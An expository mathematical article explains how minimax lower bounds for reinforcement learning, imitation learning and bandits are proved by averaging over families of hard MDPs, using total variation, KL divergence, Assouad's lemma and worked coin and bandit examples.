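# Proving lower bounds for reinforcement and imitation learning by averaging over families of hard MDPs

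## What a learning lower bound claims and the tools it needs

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner works out how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. In imitation learning, it learns from recordings of an expert instead of rewards. Theorists in both fields ask how much data learning takes. An upper bound guarantees that a certain number of samples is enough for a particular algorithm. A lower bound proves that, with fewer than a certain number of samples, no algorithm does well on every problem in some class. When the upper and lower bounds for a class agree, the number of samples needed is known up to constant factors.

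### A decision problem with three states

The usual model of the learner's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with S states and A actions. In the episodic version, each episode lasts H steps, after which the process restarts. At each step the learner picks an action, collects a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action (and, in some versions, on the step).

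Take an MDP with states "start", "good" and "bad", and episodes of H = 5 steps. Every episode begins in "start", where the learner can go left or right. Right leads to "good" or "bad" with probability 1/2 each. Left leads to "good" with probability p and otherwise to "bad". The learner then stays where it landed until the episode ends. Each step in "good" gives reward 1 and every other step gives 0, so the total reward is either 4 or 0. This simplifies a four-state example from *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020), where the learner must also choose the right moment to leave the first state.

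A policy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, in each state at each step. Its value V is its average total reward per episode. Here only the choice in "start" matters. A policy that always goes left there has value 4p, and one that always goes right has value 2. If p = 0.6, left is optimal, with value 2.4. If p = 0.4, left has value 1.6, so right is optimal.

Two yardsticks measure a learner that does not have p. One is regret, the reward an optimal policy would have earned over K episodes minus what the learner's own policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ earned, in expectation:

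$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^\star-V^{\pi_k}\right).$$

With p = 0.6, a learner that goes right in 30 episodes out of 100 has a regret of 30 × 0.4 = 12. The other is sample complexity: the number of episodes the learner needs before it can output a policy within a stated distance of the best, with a stated probability. Reward lost along the way does not count. (Some papers use the same term for the number of episodes in which the learner acts badly, which is a different quantity.)

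Suppose p is either 0.6 or 0.4 and the output policy must fall short of the best by less than 0.2. The policy must then go left more than half the time if p = 0.6 and less than half the time if p = 0.4, so a learner that succeeds in both cases can also tell them apart. Most proofs in this field use this kind of reduction, from acting well to telling instances apart.

### For every algorithm, an instance

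Call each particular MDP in a family $\mathcal F$ an instance, and write L(alg, M) for the expected loss of an algorithm on instance M, where the loss may be regret or the chance of outputting a bad policy. The minimax risk is

$$R^\star=\inf_{\text{alg}}\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal F}\ L(\text{alg},M).$$

The worst instance is chosen after the algorithm is fixed, so a lower bound $R^\star\ge r$ means that for every algorithm there is an instance on which it loses at least r (or an amount as close to r as one likes, if the family is infinite). Different algorithms may fail on different instances. For example, "always left" has no regret at p = 0.6 and loses 0.4 per episode at p = 0.4, and "always right" does the opposite.

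The claim is false if the order of the quantifiers is reversed. No single MDP is hard for every algorithm, because an algorithm that ignores its data and plays that MDP's optimal policy has zero regret there. In papers, "hard MDPs" is shorthand for a family that is hard because its members produce nearly the same data but have different optimal actions.

A direct attack on the minimax risk is awkward, since one has to find a bad instance for an algorithm about which one knows nothing. The way round it is to draw the instance at random from a known distribution ρ, the prior, and to ask for the best average loss. This is the Bayes risk, $R_\rho=\inf_{\text{alg}}\mathbb E_{M\sim\rho}\,L(\text{alg},M)$, and it never exceeds the minimax risk. The proof takes two lines:

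1. For any algorithm, the mean is at most the maximum: $\mathbb E_{M\sim\rho}\,L(\text{alg},M)\le\sup_{M}L(\text{alg},M)$.
2. Take the infimum over algorithms on both sides: $R_\rho\le R^\star$.

Any prior gives a valid lower bound, and the skill is in choosing one that gives a large bound. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) say in *Information Theory* that every lower-bound technique in their book amounts to choosing such a prior.

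The average loss is easier to handle than the worst case for two reasons. First, the prior is known, so in principle one can write down the best strategy, which is to update the prior on the data and then act to minimise the expected loss. Second, randomising doesn't help the learner. Fixing the seed of a randomised algorithm gives a deterministic one, and the randomised algorithm's average loss is the mean of the deterministic algorithms' average losses over seeds. At least one seed does no worse than that mean, so a proof need only consider deterministic learners.

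Randomizing can, however, reduce the worst-case loss. Suppose the learner in the three-state MDP must choose with no data. Going left with probability 1/2 loses 0.2 per episode whether p is 0.6 or 0.4, while either fixed choice loses 0.4 in one of the two cases. Averaged over the two cases, all three strategies lose 0.2.

Polyanskiy and Wu prove that for a finite family with losses bounded below, some prior has a Bayes risk equal to the minimax risk, so replacing the maximum with an average need not weaken the lower bound. This can fail for infinite families. In one of their examples, the learner has no data, guesses a whole number, and loses 1 if the hidden number is larger. For any fixed prior, the learner can make the expected loss arbitrarily small by guessing a large enough number, so every Bayes risk is 0, but the minimax risk is 1.

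With a poorly chosen prior, the average loss can be far smaller than the worst-case loss. If an algorithm fails on one instance in a thousand and does perfectly on the rest, its average loss under a uniform prior is a thousandth of its worst-case loss. In a useful family, every learner has to fail on a sizeable share of the members. Assouad's lemma is one way to guarantee this, by breaking the family into many two-way choices.

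### How well any test can tell two instances apart

Each two-way choice is a question about two distributions, P and Q, of the data that the two instances produce. Total variation (TV) measures how far apart they are:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{A}\,\bigl(P(A)-Q(A)\bigr)=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|=1-\sum_x\min\bigl(P(x),Q(x)\bigr).$$

It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Its importance here comes from an exact link with testing. A test reads the data and names P or Q. Let A be the set of outcomes on which it names P. The test errs with probability 1 − P(A) when P is true and Q(A) when Q is true, and the two errors add up to 1 − (P(A) − Q(A)). The best test makes the difference as large as possible, so

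$$\min_{\text{tests}}\ \bigl[\text{error under }P+\text{error under }Q\bigr]=1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Half of this is the Bayes risk of the testing problem when both distributions are equally likely beforehand. The identity holds for tests of any complexity and any computing time, so a lower bound based on it also covers algorithms that have not yet been written.

TV is hard to compute for long data sets, because there is no simple rule for how it grows with the number of observations. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has one:

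$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

with the natural logarithm. It is zero only when P = Q, has no upper limit and can change when P and Q swap places. Over independent observations it adds up, so n independent samples have n times the KL of one. The standard routine is to compute the KL, then convert it into a bound on TV. Two conversions matter:

$$\text{Pinsker: }\ \mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}}\qquad\qquad\text{Bretagnolle–Huber: }\ \mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$$

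Pinsker's inequality becomes empty at KL = 2. From there on its right-hand side is at least 1, and TV never exceeds 1 anyway. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, points out how bad this is: from Pinsker alone one cannot even show that two distributions with a KL of 2.01 overlap by any fixed amount. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1 for every finite KL. Its proof is short enough to give whole. Since the larger of P(x) and Q(x) sums to 1 + TV and the smaller sums to 1 − TV,

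$$1-\mathrm{TV}^2=\sum_x\max(P,Q)\cdot\sum_x\min(P,Q)\ \ge\ \Bigl(\sum_x\sqrt{PQ}\Bigr)^2\ \ge\ e^{-\mathrm{KL}},$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and then Jensen's.

Pinsker is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber when the KL is small, but by a factor of at most √2, as Canonne shows. The two bounds cross at a KL of about 1.6, according to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024). Many papers use a weaker form of Bretagnolle–Huber that is easier to remember, in which the two errors of any test add up to at least $\tfrac12e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, improve the constant from 1/2 to $e^{-1/e}$, about 0.69, which rarely changes a conclusion.

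### One coin

A coin lands heads with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. How many tosses does it take to tell which?

After n tosses, the expected number of heads differs between the two cases by 2εn, while the standard deviation of the count is about √n/2. Heuristically, the difference is detectable once 2εn is well above √n/2, which requires n of order 1/ε².

The proof that no cleverer reading of the tosses does better runs through KL. For one toss,

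$$\mathrm{KL}=2\varepsilon\log\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\approx 8\varepsilon^2,$$

and it is at most 9ε² whenever ε ≤ 1/4. For n tosses it is n times as large. Now require an error of at most δ in each case. The errors then add up to at most 2δ, so TV must be at least 1 − 2δ. Pinsker turns this into n · KL ≥ 2(1 − 2δ)², and Bretagnolle–Huber into n · KL ≥ log(1/(4δ(1 − δ))). For ε = 0.1 the KL of one toss is 0.081, and the numbers come out as follows. The last column is the number of tosses at which a simple majority vote reaches the target, by the normal approximation.

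| Allowed error δ | Necessary, by Pinsker | Necessary, by Bretagnolle–Huber | Enough for a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 13 | about 40 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 40 | about 130 |
| 0.001 | 25 | 69 | about 230 |

Pinsker's lower bound never exceeds 25 tosses, however small δ is, because the KL passes 2 there. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound keeps growing with log(1/δ). Majority voting succeeds within log(1/δ)/(2ε²) tosses by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its mean, so the Bretagnolle–Huber bound grows at the right rate and is off by a factor of about three in this table. A gap like this is typical, and few authors try to improve the constants. Canonne's version of the example compares a fair coin with one of bias 1/2 + ε. Those two coins are half as far apart, so the KL per toss is a quarter as large and about four times as many tosses are needed.

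The three-state MDP is this coin in disguise. Let p be 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. Going left tosses the coin. Going right tosses a fair coin in both instances and so reveals nothing. To bound the regret over K episodes, hand the learner the results of K left moves in advance, which can only help it. In each episode its choice between left and right is then a test between the two instances, and the wrong choice costs 4ε. With both instances equally likely, the average regret is at least

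$$K\cdot4\varepsilon\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{2},\qquad\text{where}\quad \mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot 9K\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ by Pinsker.}$$

We still have to choose the gap ε. The learner soon finds the better action if ε is large, and each mistake adds almost no regret if ε is tiny. Setting ε = 1/(4√K) keeps TV below 0.54 and gives an average regret of more than 0.23√K, so the regret is at least that large on one of the two instances. For 10,000 episodes, that is at least 23. The pair of MDPs depends on K, and the gap for 10,000 episodes is ten times smaller than the gap for 100.

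### Where the data come from

So far the learner has gathered its own data, by interaction. It chooses the actions and bears the cost of trying bad ones. The KL between two instances then depends on how often the learner visits the place where they differ, and handing over K free tosses, as above, is too generous once there are many actions to try. (The exact formula needs its own treatment.)

With a fixed dataset, the learner has N samples that someone else logged and cannot ask for more. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of three standard settings, along with interaction and access to a simulator that returns a sample for any state and action on request. If the logged data in the three-state MDP contains only the action right, the logs have the same distribution under both instances. TV is then 0 and the two errors of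 any test add up to 1 for any N, because the log doesn't cover the action that distinguishes the instances.

Demonstrations are N trajectories of an expert, usually without the rewards. In the three-state MDP, an optimal expert goes left exactly when p is above 1/2, so a single trajectory shows which action is optimal, however small ε is. Shrinking the gap made the coin example hard, but it does not make imitation harder here. A lower bound for imitation therefore has to rely on states that the demonstrations never reach.

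## Assouad's lemma step by step

The coin calculation compares two instances, so it accounts for only one kind of mistake. An MDP has many states, and the learner can make a mistake in each of them. Assouad's lemma splits a problem with d separate binary choices into d testing problems and adds up their errors.

Patrice Assouad published the lemma in 1983. It became widely known through Yu's *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam* (1997), which connects it with Le Cam's and Fano's methods. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) still names these three as the lower-bound techniques that statisticians use widely. Yu's version, which the blog post *paper a (long time period)* (2009) restates, compares the data under single pairs of strings. A sharper version in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) compares averages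 over many strings. The statement below is the sharper version, nearly as it appears in *Transfer Learning in High-Dimensional Clustering* (2026).

### The statement

Label the instances with strings v of d bits, so that there are $2^d$ of them. Let $P_v$ be the distribution of the whole data set under instance v. The learner reads the data and produces an output a, which might be a policy, and its loss is L(a, v). Fix some rule that reads a guess $\hat v(a)$ of the string off the output. The lemma needs the loss to be at least Δ for every wrong bit:

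$$L(a,v)\ \ge\ \Delta\cdot\#\{j:\hat v_j(a)\ne v_j\}\qquad\text{for every output }a\text{ and string }v.$$

The count on the right is the Hamming distance between the guess and the truth. For each bit j, let $P_{j,0}$ be the average of $P_v$ over the $2^{d-1}$ strings whose j-th bit is 0, and define $P_{j,1}$ likewise. These mixtures describe the data when someone fixes bit j and tosses a fair coin for each of the others. Then every learner satisfies

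$$\frac1{2^d}\sum_v \mathbb E_v\,L\ \ \ge\ \ \frac{\Delta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\bigl(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_{j,0},P_{j,1})\bigr).$$

The left side is an average loss under the uniform prior on strings, so it bounds the minimax risk from below. The right side is at most dΔ/2, the expected loss of a learner that guesses every bit without data when each wrong bit adds exactly Δ to the loss.

### The proof

Fix any learner.

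1. Average over all strings. By the condition on the loss, the average loss is at least $\Delta\cdot2^{-d}\sum_v\sum_j P_v(\hat v_j\ne v_j)$.
2. Exchange the two sums. The bound becomes $\Delta\sum_j e_j$, where $e_j=2^{-d}\sum_v P_v(\hat v_j\ne v_j)$ is the chance of getting bit j wrong when the string is random.
3. Treat each bit as a two-way test. Half the strings have $v_j=0$ and half have $v_j=1$, so $e_j=\tfrac12P_{j,0}(\hat v_j=1)+\tfrac12P_{j,1}(\hat v_j=0)$. This is the average error of a test between the two mixtures, and no test gets it below $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_{j,0},P_{j,1}))$. Summing over j proves the lemma.
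4. Replace the mixtures with neighbours. Pair each string v that has $v_j=0$ with $v^{(j)}$, the same string with bit j flipped. The difference of the mixtures is the average of the differences $P_v-P_{v^{(j)}}$, and the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. (TV is convex, in other words.) Hence

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{j,0},P_{j,1})\le\frac1{2^{d-1}}\sum_{v:\,v_j=0}\mathrm{TV}(P_v,P_{v^{(j)}})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{average loss}\ \ge\ \frac{d\Delta}{2}\Bigl(1-\max_{\text{neighbours}}\mathrm{TV}\Bigr).$$

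The bound also covers randomised learners, because adding the random seed to the data leaves every total variation distance unchanged (*Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets*, 2026).

Step 4 amounts to telling the learner all the other bits before it guesses bit j. This can only help the learner, and it sometimes makes the bound much weaker. For example, suppose the data reveal only the parity of v (whether it has an even or odd number of ones). Flipping any bit changes the parity, so neighbours have a TV of 1 and step 4 gives a bound of zero. But for d ≥ 2 the parity alone carries no information about any single bit, so the mixtures are identical and step 3 gives dΔ/2, which is exact when the loss is Δ per wrong bit. Most proofs use neighbours anyway, because a mixture of $2^{d-1}$ data distributions is usually too complicated to compute.

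### First condition: the loss adds up over bits

The MDPs are often designed so that the condition holds. If every episode starts in one of d states with equal probability, and the wrong action in any of them adds g to the loss, then each state with a wrong action adds g/d to the expected loss of an episode, so Δ = g/d.

Assouad's lemma works poorly for all-or-nothing losses. If the loss is 1 whenever at least one bit is wrong, the largest valid Δ is 1/d, so the lemma gives (1 − TV)/2, the same bound as for a single bit.

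When the loss is a distance, we usually guess the string whose instance is nearest to the output. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the output to the true instance is at least half the distance between the true instance and the guessed one. *On the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimator for Gaussian location mixture densities* (2017) uses a squared distance between densities. Squaring turns the half into a quarter, so its bound has a factor of 1/8 where the lemma above has 1/2.

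The lecture slides *Testing multiple hypotheses, Fano and Assouad* (Han, 2021) give a bound that starts with Δ/2, but it should start with Δ/4. They assume only that the losses of any one output under two strings add up to at least Δ times the Hamming distance between the strings. Decoding each output as the string under which its loss is smallest then guarantees a loss of at least Δ/2 per wrong bit, which leads to Δ/4 in the bound. The parity example shows that Δ/2 is too large. Take d = 3, and let the learner report "even" or "odd", losing 1 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. Strings at distance 1 or 3 have different parities, so their losses add up to 3. Strings at distance 2 have the same parity, so their losses add up to 2 or 4. The slides' condition therefore holds with Δ = 1, and their bound is 1.5, but a learner that sees the parity always loses exactly 1.

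The constant Δ/2 is valid if the loss is a sum of d terms, one per bit, and each term's values at the two settings of its bit add up to at least Δ. Yu's version and *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* both state the condition this way. The constant affects the numerical value of a bound but not how it grows with d or the sample size.

### Second condition: one flip barely changes the data

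The total variation distance between neighbours only needs to be bounded away from 1. *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* requires it to be at most 1/4, so the average error on every bit is at least 3/8.

The standard way to keep neighbours close is to let each bit affect a small part of the problem. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) uses a family in which bit j changes the next-state probabilities only in the states labelled j. Samples from any other state contribute zero KL between neighbours that differ in bit j. The Gaussian mixture paper gets a similar effect from random sampling, because each bit moves one of k clusters by a distance δ and only about one sample in k comes from that cluster. With n samples, its bound on the TV between neighbours is $\sqrt{n(e^{\delta^2}-1)/(2k)}$, so for fixed n, a larger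 k allows a larger δ at the same TV bound.

Neighbours need not all be close, since step 4 only uses the average TV. The policy mirror descent paper relies on this, and it also uses the lemma in reverse to get a lower bound on sample complexity. If a learner gets at most 3d/8 bits wrong on average, the lemma implies that the average TV is at least 1/4. Each of the learner's N queries gives information about only one bit, so by Pinsker's inequality N must grow at least in proportion to d.

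### Ten coins

A learner tosses each of ten coins 400 times, then bets on heads or tails for one further toss of each coin. Coin j lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε if $v_j=1$ and 1/2 − ε if $v_j=0$, where ε = 0.0125. Each of the 1,024 possible vectors $v$ defines one instance. A bet on the likelier side wins with probability 0.5125 and a bet on the other side with probability 0.4875, so each bet on the less likely side lowers the expected number of wins by 0.025, and these losses add up over the coins.

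Two neighbouring instances differ in one coin, and the other nine add nothing to the KL. One toss of the coin that differs has a KL of about 8ε² = 0.00125, so 400 tosses have about 0.5. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the neighbours' TV by 1/2. By the lemma the learner misjudges each coin with probability at least 1/4 on average over the instances, and its total expected loss is at least

$$10\times0.025\times\tfrac14=0.0625.$$

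So for any learner, at least one of the 1,024 instances costs it 0.0625 or more.

The same steps work for other values of ε. With d coins and n tosses of each, they give a lower bound of $d\,\varepsilon\,(1-2\varepsilon\sqrt n)$. This is largest at ε = 1/(4√n), where it equals d/(8√n). For n = 400, that is ε = 0.0125. The table shows the bound for other values of ε. Its last column uses the normal approximation to compute the average loss of a learner that bets with the majority of each coin's tosses, which is the best average loss any learner can achieve on this family.

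| ε | Cost of a wrong bet | Lower bound, by Pinsker | Lower bound, by affinity | Loss of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.077 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.062 | 0.085 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.023 |

As in the three-state MDP, each mistake adds little to the loss when ε is small, and mistakes are rare when ε is large. The affinity column comes from the version of the lemma in *The Brouwer Lecture 2005*, which replaces the KL with the sum $\rho=\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}$ from the proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. Over n independent samples ρ becomes ρⁿ, so TV is at most $\sqrt{1-\rho^{2n}}$. For these coins ρ² = 1 − 4ε². This bound on TV stays below 1 for every ε < 1/2, while Pinsker's can exceed 1, so even a badly chosen ε gives a positive lower bound.

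Using all 1,024 instances gives a larger lower bound than using only two, one in which all ten coins lean towards heads and one in which all ten lean towards tails. With only two, the data from every coin help to tell the instances apart, so the gap has to shrink by a factor of √10 to keep TV at 1/2, and the same arithmetic gives a bound of only 0.02.

The bound also holds when the 4,000 tosses are split unevenly among the coins. The TV for a coin grows at most with the square root of its number of tosses, and an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the mean TV is still at most 1/2. The bound holds even if the learner chooses which coin to toss next based on earlier results. The proof then uses each coin's expected number of tosses instead of a fixed number. Two neighbouring instances may give different expected numbers, but Pinsker's inequality works with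 either, so the proof can use the smaller one, and its average over all coins and pairs is still at most 400. The policy mirror descent paper handles queries that depend on earlier answers in much the same way. In general, though, the amount of information such a learner collects is harder to work out because it depends on the learner's own decisions, and Chen, Foster and colleagues identify this as the difficulty of using the classical methods for interactive learning.

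If the learner incurred the full loss whenever it got any of the ten coins wrong, the majority vote would fail about 97% of the time at ε = 0.0125. The lemma's lower bound on the failure rate is only 25%, because Δ is 1/10 for that loss.

Even with an additive loss, the lemma's constant can be too small. In one of Han's examples, the learner estimates d unknown means under squared error, each from one observation with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The hard instances set every mean to +δ or −δ. Getting a sign wrong adds at least δ² to the loss, so the lemma gives a lower bound of $d\,\delta^2\,(1-\Phi(\delta/\sigma))$, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The best δ is about 1.2σ, which gives 0.17dσ². The true minimax risk is dσ², so the bound has the right dependence on d and σ but is too small by a factor of about six. Audibert's *Fast learning rates in statistical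 inference through aggregation* refines the lemma to get sharp constants by taking more account of the shape of the loss.

### Policies that output probabilities

So far the guess for each bit has been 0 or 1, but a policy can take action 1 in state j with any probability $q_j$. If $v_j$ is the best action there, the policy picks the wrong action with probability $|q_j-v_j|$. Rounding $q_j$ to the nearer bit gives a guess of 0 or 1 again but loses a factor of two, because when $v_j=0$, a policy with $q_j=0.51$ rounds to the wrong bit and still chooses correctly 49% of the time. Some states also matter more than others because episodes visit them more often.

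Koch, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Weak Signals*, prove a version that handles both complications. Let $w_j\ge0$ be the cost of a wrong action at place j, and suppose that all neighbours have a TV of at most τ. Then every rule that turns data into probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_d$ satisfies

$$\frac1{2^d}\sum_v\mathbb E_v\Bigl[\sum_{j=1}^d w_j\,|q_j-v_j|\Bigr]\ \ge\ \frac{1-\tau}{2}\sum_{j=1}^d w_j.$$

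The proof pairs neighbours as before. For a string v with $v_j=0$ and its neighbour $v^{(j)}$, the two expected errors at place j add up to

$$\mathbb E_v[q_j]+\mathbb E_{v^{(j)}}[1-q_j]=1-\bigl(\mathbb E_{v^{(j)}}[q_j]-\mathbb E_v[q_j]\bigr).$$

It remains to check that the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most TV when the distribution changes. This expectation is the integral, over thresholds u from 0 to 1, of the probability that the quantity exceeds u. Each of these is the probability of an event, so it changes by at most TV, and so does the integral. Summing over pairs and places with the weights $w_j$ finishes the proof, with no loss from rounding.

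*Geometry, Computation, and Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (2019) had already used a weighted form of the lemma, with a separate weight and TV for each coordinate, so the gap can differ between coordinates. In the coin example, a coin with only 100 tosses can have ε = 0.025, and it adds 0.0125 to the bound. A coin with 1,600 tosses needs ε = 0.00625 and adds about 0.003. A proof can therefore use larger gaps in states with little data.

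Koch and colleagues apply their version of the lemma to a company that decides which groups of users should get a new treatment, when the effects are as small as the noise in their estimates. Each group is weighted by its share of users. In the hard family, every group has an effect of +t or −t, and the estimate for each group has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Neighbours differ in the sign of one group's effect and have an exact TV of 2Φ(t/σ) − 1, so the average regret is at least tΦ(−t/σ). This bound is largest at t ≈ 0.75σ, if the model allows effects that large, and is then 0.17σ however many groups there are. The rule "treat the groups whose estimated effect is positive" never has a larger regret than this, so the lemma gives the minimax regret exactly. The calculation for the ten coins is almost the same. With the exact TV in place of Pinsker's bound, the best ε is about 0.019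 and the lower bound rises from 0.0625 to 0.085.

The second application needs fractional guesses even when the policy is deterministic. If effects vary smoothly between similar groups, an instance can't flip the sign of one group's effect on its own, so each bit sets the sign for a whole region of neighbouring groups. A policy may treat only some of the groups in a region, so its guess for that region's bit is the weighted share of groups it treats, a number between 0 and 1. The proof keeps the TV between instances that differ in one bit at or below 0.38, so the average error is at least 0.31 per region. The resulting bound matches, up to a constant, the regret of policies that average the estimates over nearby groups.

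## When the learner chooses its own data

In a multi-armed bandit, the learner has A actions, called arms. In each of T rounds, it pulls one arm and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution. It never sees what rewards the other arms would have given. A bandit is an MDP with one state and one step per episode, so T is the number of episodes.

The coin calculations multiplied the KL of one toss by a known number of tosses, such as 400 per coin. In a bandit, the number of times the learner pulls each arm need not be fixed in advance. It can depend on luck, since a learner might drop an arm after three losses in a row, and on the instance, since most learners pull an arm more often when it is good. The TV between neighbouring instances therefore depends on the learner, and the proof has to cover every learner.

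### The KL between two histories

Fix a learner and two instances M and M′. The data are now the whole history, that is, the list of arms pulled and rewards received. Its probability under M is

$$P_M(a_1,r_1,\dots,a_T,r_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(a_t\mid\text{past})\;p_M(r_t\mid a_t),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the probability that the learner picks $a_t$ given everything it has seen so far, and $p_M(\cdot\mid a)$ is the reward distribution of arm a. Under M′ the factors $p_M$ become $p_{M'}$, but the factors $\pi_t$ stay the same. The learner doesn't know which instance it faces, so after the same past it picks each arm with the same probability. In the ratio $P_M/P_{M'}$ these factors cancel.

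Now take the logarithm of the ratio and average it under M. Each round contributes the KL between the two reward distributions of whichever arm the learner pulls in that round. Grouping the rounds by arm gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_M\|P_{M'})=\sum_{a}\mathbb E_M[N_a]\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_M(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,p_{M'}(\cdot\mid a)\bigr),$$

where $N_a$ is the number of times the learner pulls arm a. The learner's rule still matters, but only through the expected counts.

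In a two-round example with instances M and M′, arm 1 wins with probability 1/2 in both. Arm 2 wins with probability 1/2 in M and 3/4 in M′. The learner pulls arm 2 first, then stays with it after a win and switches to arm 1 after a loss.

| History | Probability under M | Probability under M′ |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 2 wins, arm 2 wins | 1/4 | 9/16 |
| Arm 2 wins, arm 2 loses | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| Arm 2 loses, arm 1 wins | 1/4 | 1/8 |
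| Arm 2 loses, arm 1 loses | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The KL computed directly from the table is ¾ log(4/3), or about 0.216. The formula gives the same number, since the learner pulls arm 2 an average of 1.5 times under M and the KL of one pull is ½ log(4/3). In the other direction, the learner pulls arm 2 an average of 1.75 times, because it wins more often under M′, and the KL is about 0.229.

The same cancellation works in an MDP. If two MDPs differ only in their transition probabilities $p_h$ and $p'_h$, then

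$$\mathrm{KL}(P_M\|P_{M'})=\sum_{h,s,a}\mathbb E_M[N_{h,s,a}]\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,p'_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\bigr),$$

where $N_{h,s,a}$ counts the episodes in which the learner takes action a in state s at step h. Places where the two MDPs agree add nothing. In the three-state MDP, for example, the KL is the expected number of left moves times the KL of one toss. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove the formula for learners that decide for themselves when to stop, with the counts running up to that moment. The decision to stop depends only on the history, so it cancels too. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, call the bandit version the divergence decomposition lemma and take it from Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook *Bandit Algorithms* (2020).

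Every outcome possible under M must also be possible under M′. Otherwise a single observation can rule out M′, and the KL divergence is infinite. Hard instances therefore usually perturb probabilities near 1/2 rather than near 0 or 1.

### A lower bound for bandits

The classic bound, that every learner has regret of order √(AT) on some bandit, comes from *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002). Later textbooks prove it with the following family. In the reference instance, every arm gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. In instance a, arm a gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 + ε and the other arms are unchanged. These A instances form a single-change family, since each improves one action of the reference. Write $\mathbb E_0$ for averages under the reference and $\mathbb E_a$ for averages under instance a.

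In instance a, each pull of an arm other than a adds ε to the regret, so the regret is $\varepsilon(T-\mathbb E_a[N_a])$. A lower bound on the regret therefore requires an upper bound on $\mathbb E_a[N_a]$, the expected number of times the learner pulls arm a.

1. Compare instance a with the reference. The fraction $N_a/T$ lies between 0 and 1, so its expectation changes by at most the TV between the two histories: $\mathbb E_a[N_a]\le\mathbb E_0[N_a]+T\cdot\mathrm{TV}$.
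2. Bound the TV. The two instances differ only in arm a, and the KL of one pull is $-\tfrac12\log(1-4\varepsilon^2)$, which is at most 4ε² when ε ≤ 1/4. By the KL formula and Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\varepsilon\sqrt{2\,\mathbb E_0[N_a]}$.
3. Average over the A instances. Under the reference the expected pulls add up to T, so their average is T/A. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of their square roots is at most √(T/A). Hence

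$$\frac1A\sum_a\mathbb E_a[N_a]\ \le\ \frac TA+\varepsilon T\sqrt{\frac{2T}{A}}.$$

4. Put this into the regret, which on average over the instances is at least

$$\varepsilon T\left(1-\frac1A-\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2T}{A}}\right).$$

5. Choose the gap. The expression is largest at $\varepsilon=\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\left(1-\frac1A\right)\sqrt{A/T}$, where it equals

$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt2}\left(1-\frac1A\right)^2\sqrt{AT}.$$

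This gap is below 1/4 whenever T ≥ 2A. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use the same proof for MDPs, with the number of possible hiding places replacing A. Their formula at this step mistakenly omits the square on the factor 1 − 1/A.

For A = 10 and T = 10,000, the best gap is about 0.01 and the average regret is at least about 45. A learner that pulled arms at random would have regret of about 90 on the same instances. To keep its regret per round below 0.01 on every ten-armed bandit, a learner needs more than about 2,000 rounds.

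The constant could be better, because the KL of one pull is close to 2ε² for small ε. Using that value instead of 4ε² raises the bound from 45 to 64, with a gap of 0.014. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, state the result as √(AT)/20, which is only 16 here. They say they know of no other technique for proving lower bounds for bandits.

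The √(AT) rate in the lower bound cannot be improved, because the KL-UCB-switch strategy has regret at most a constant times √(AT) on every bandit with rewards between 0 and 1. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) calls such a strategy optimal in the distribution-free sense.

### Why the proof averages over arms

The factor √A appears because the learner has to divide T pulls among A arms. Suppose the proof instead assumed that the learner sees T results from every arm, as in the three-state MDP. The count in step 2 would then be T for each arm, and the same arithmetic would give only 14 instead of 45. The bound would grow like √T and no longer increase with the number of arms.

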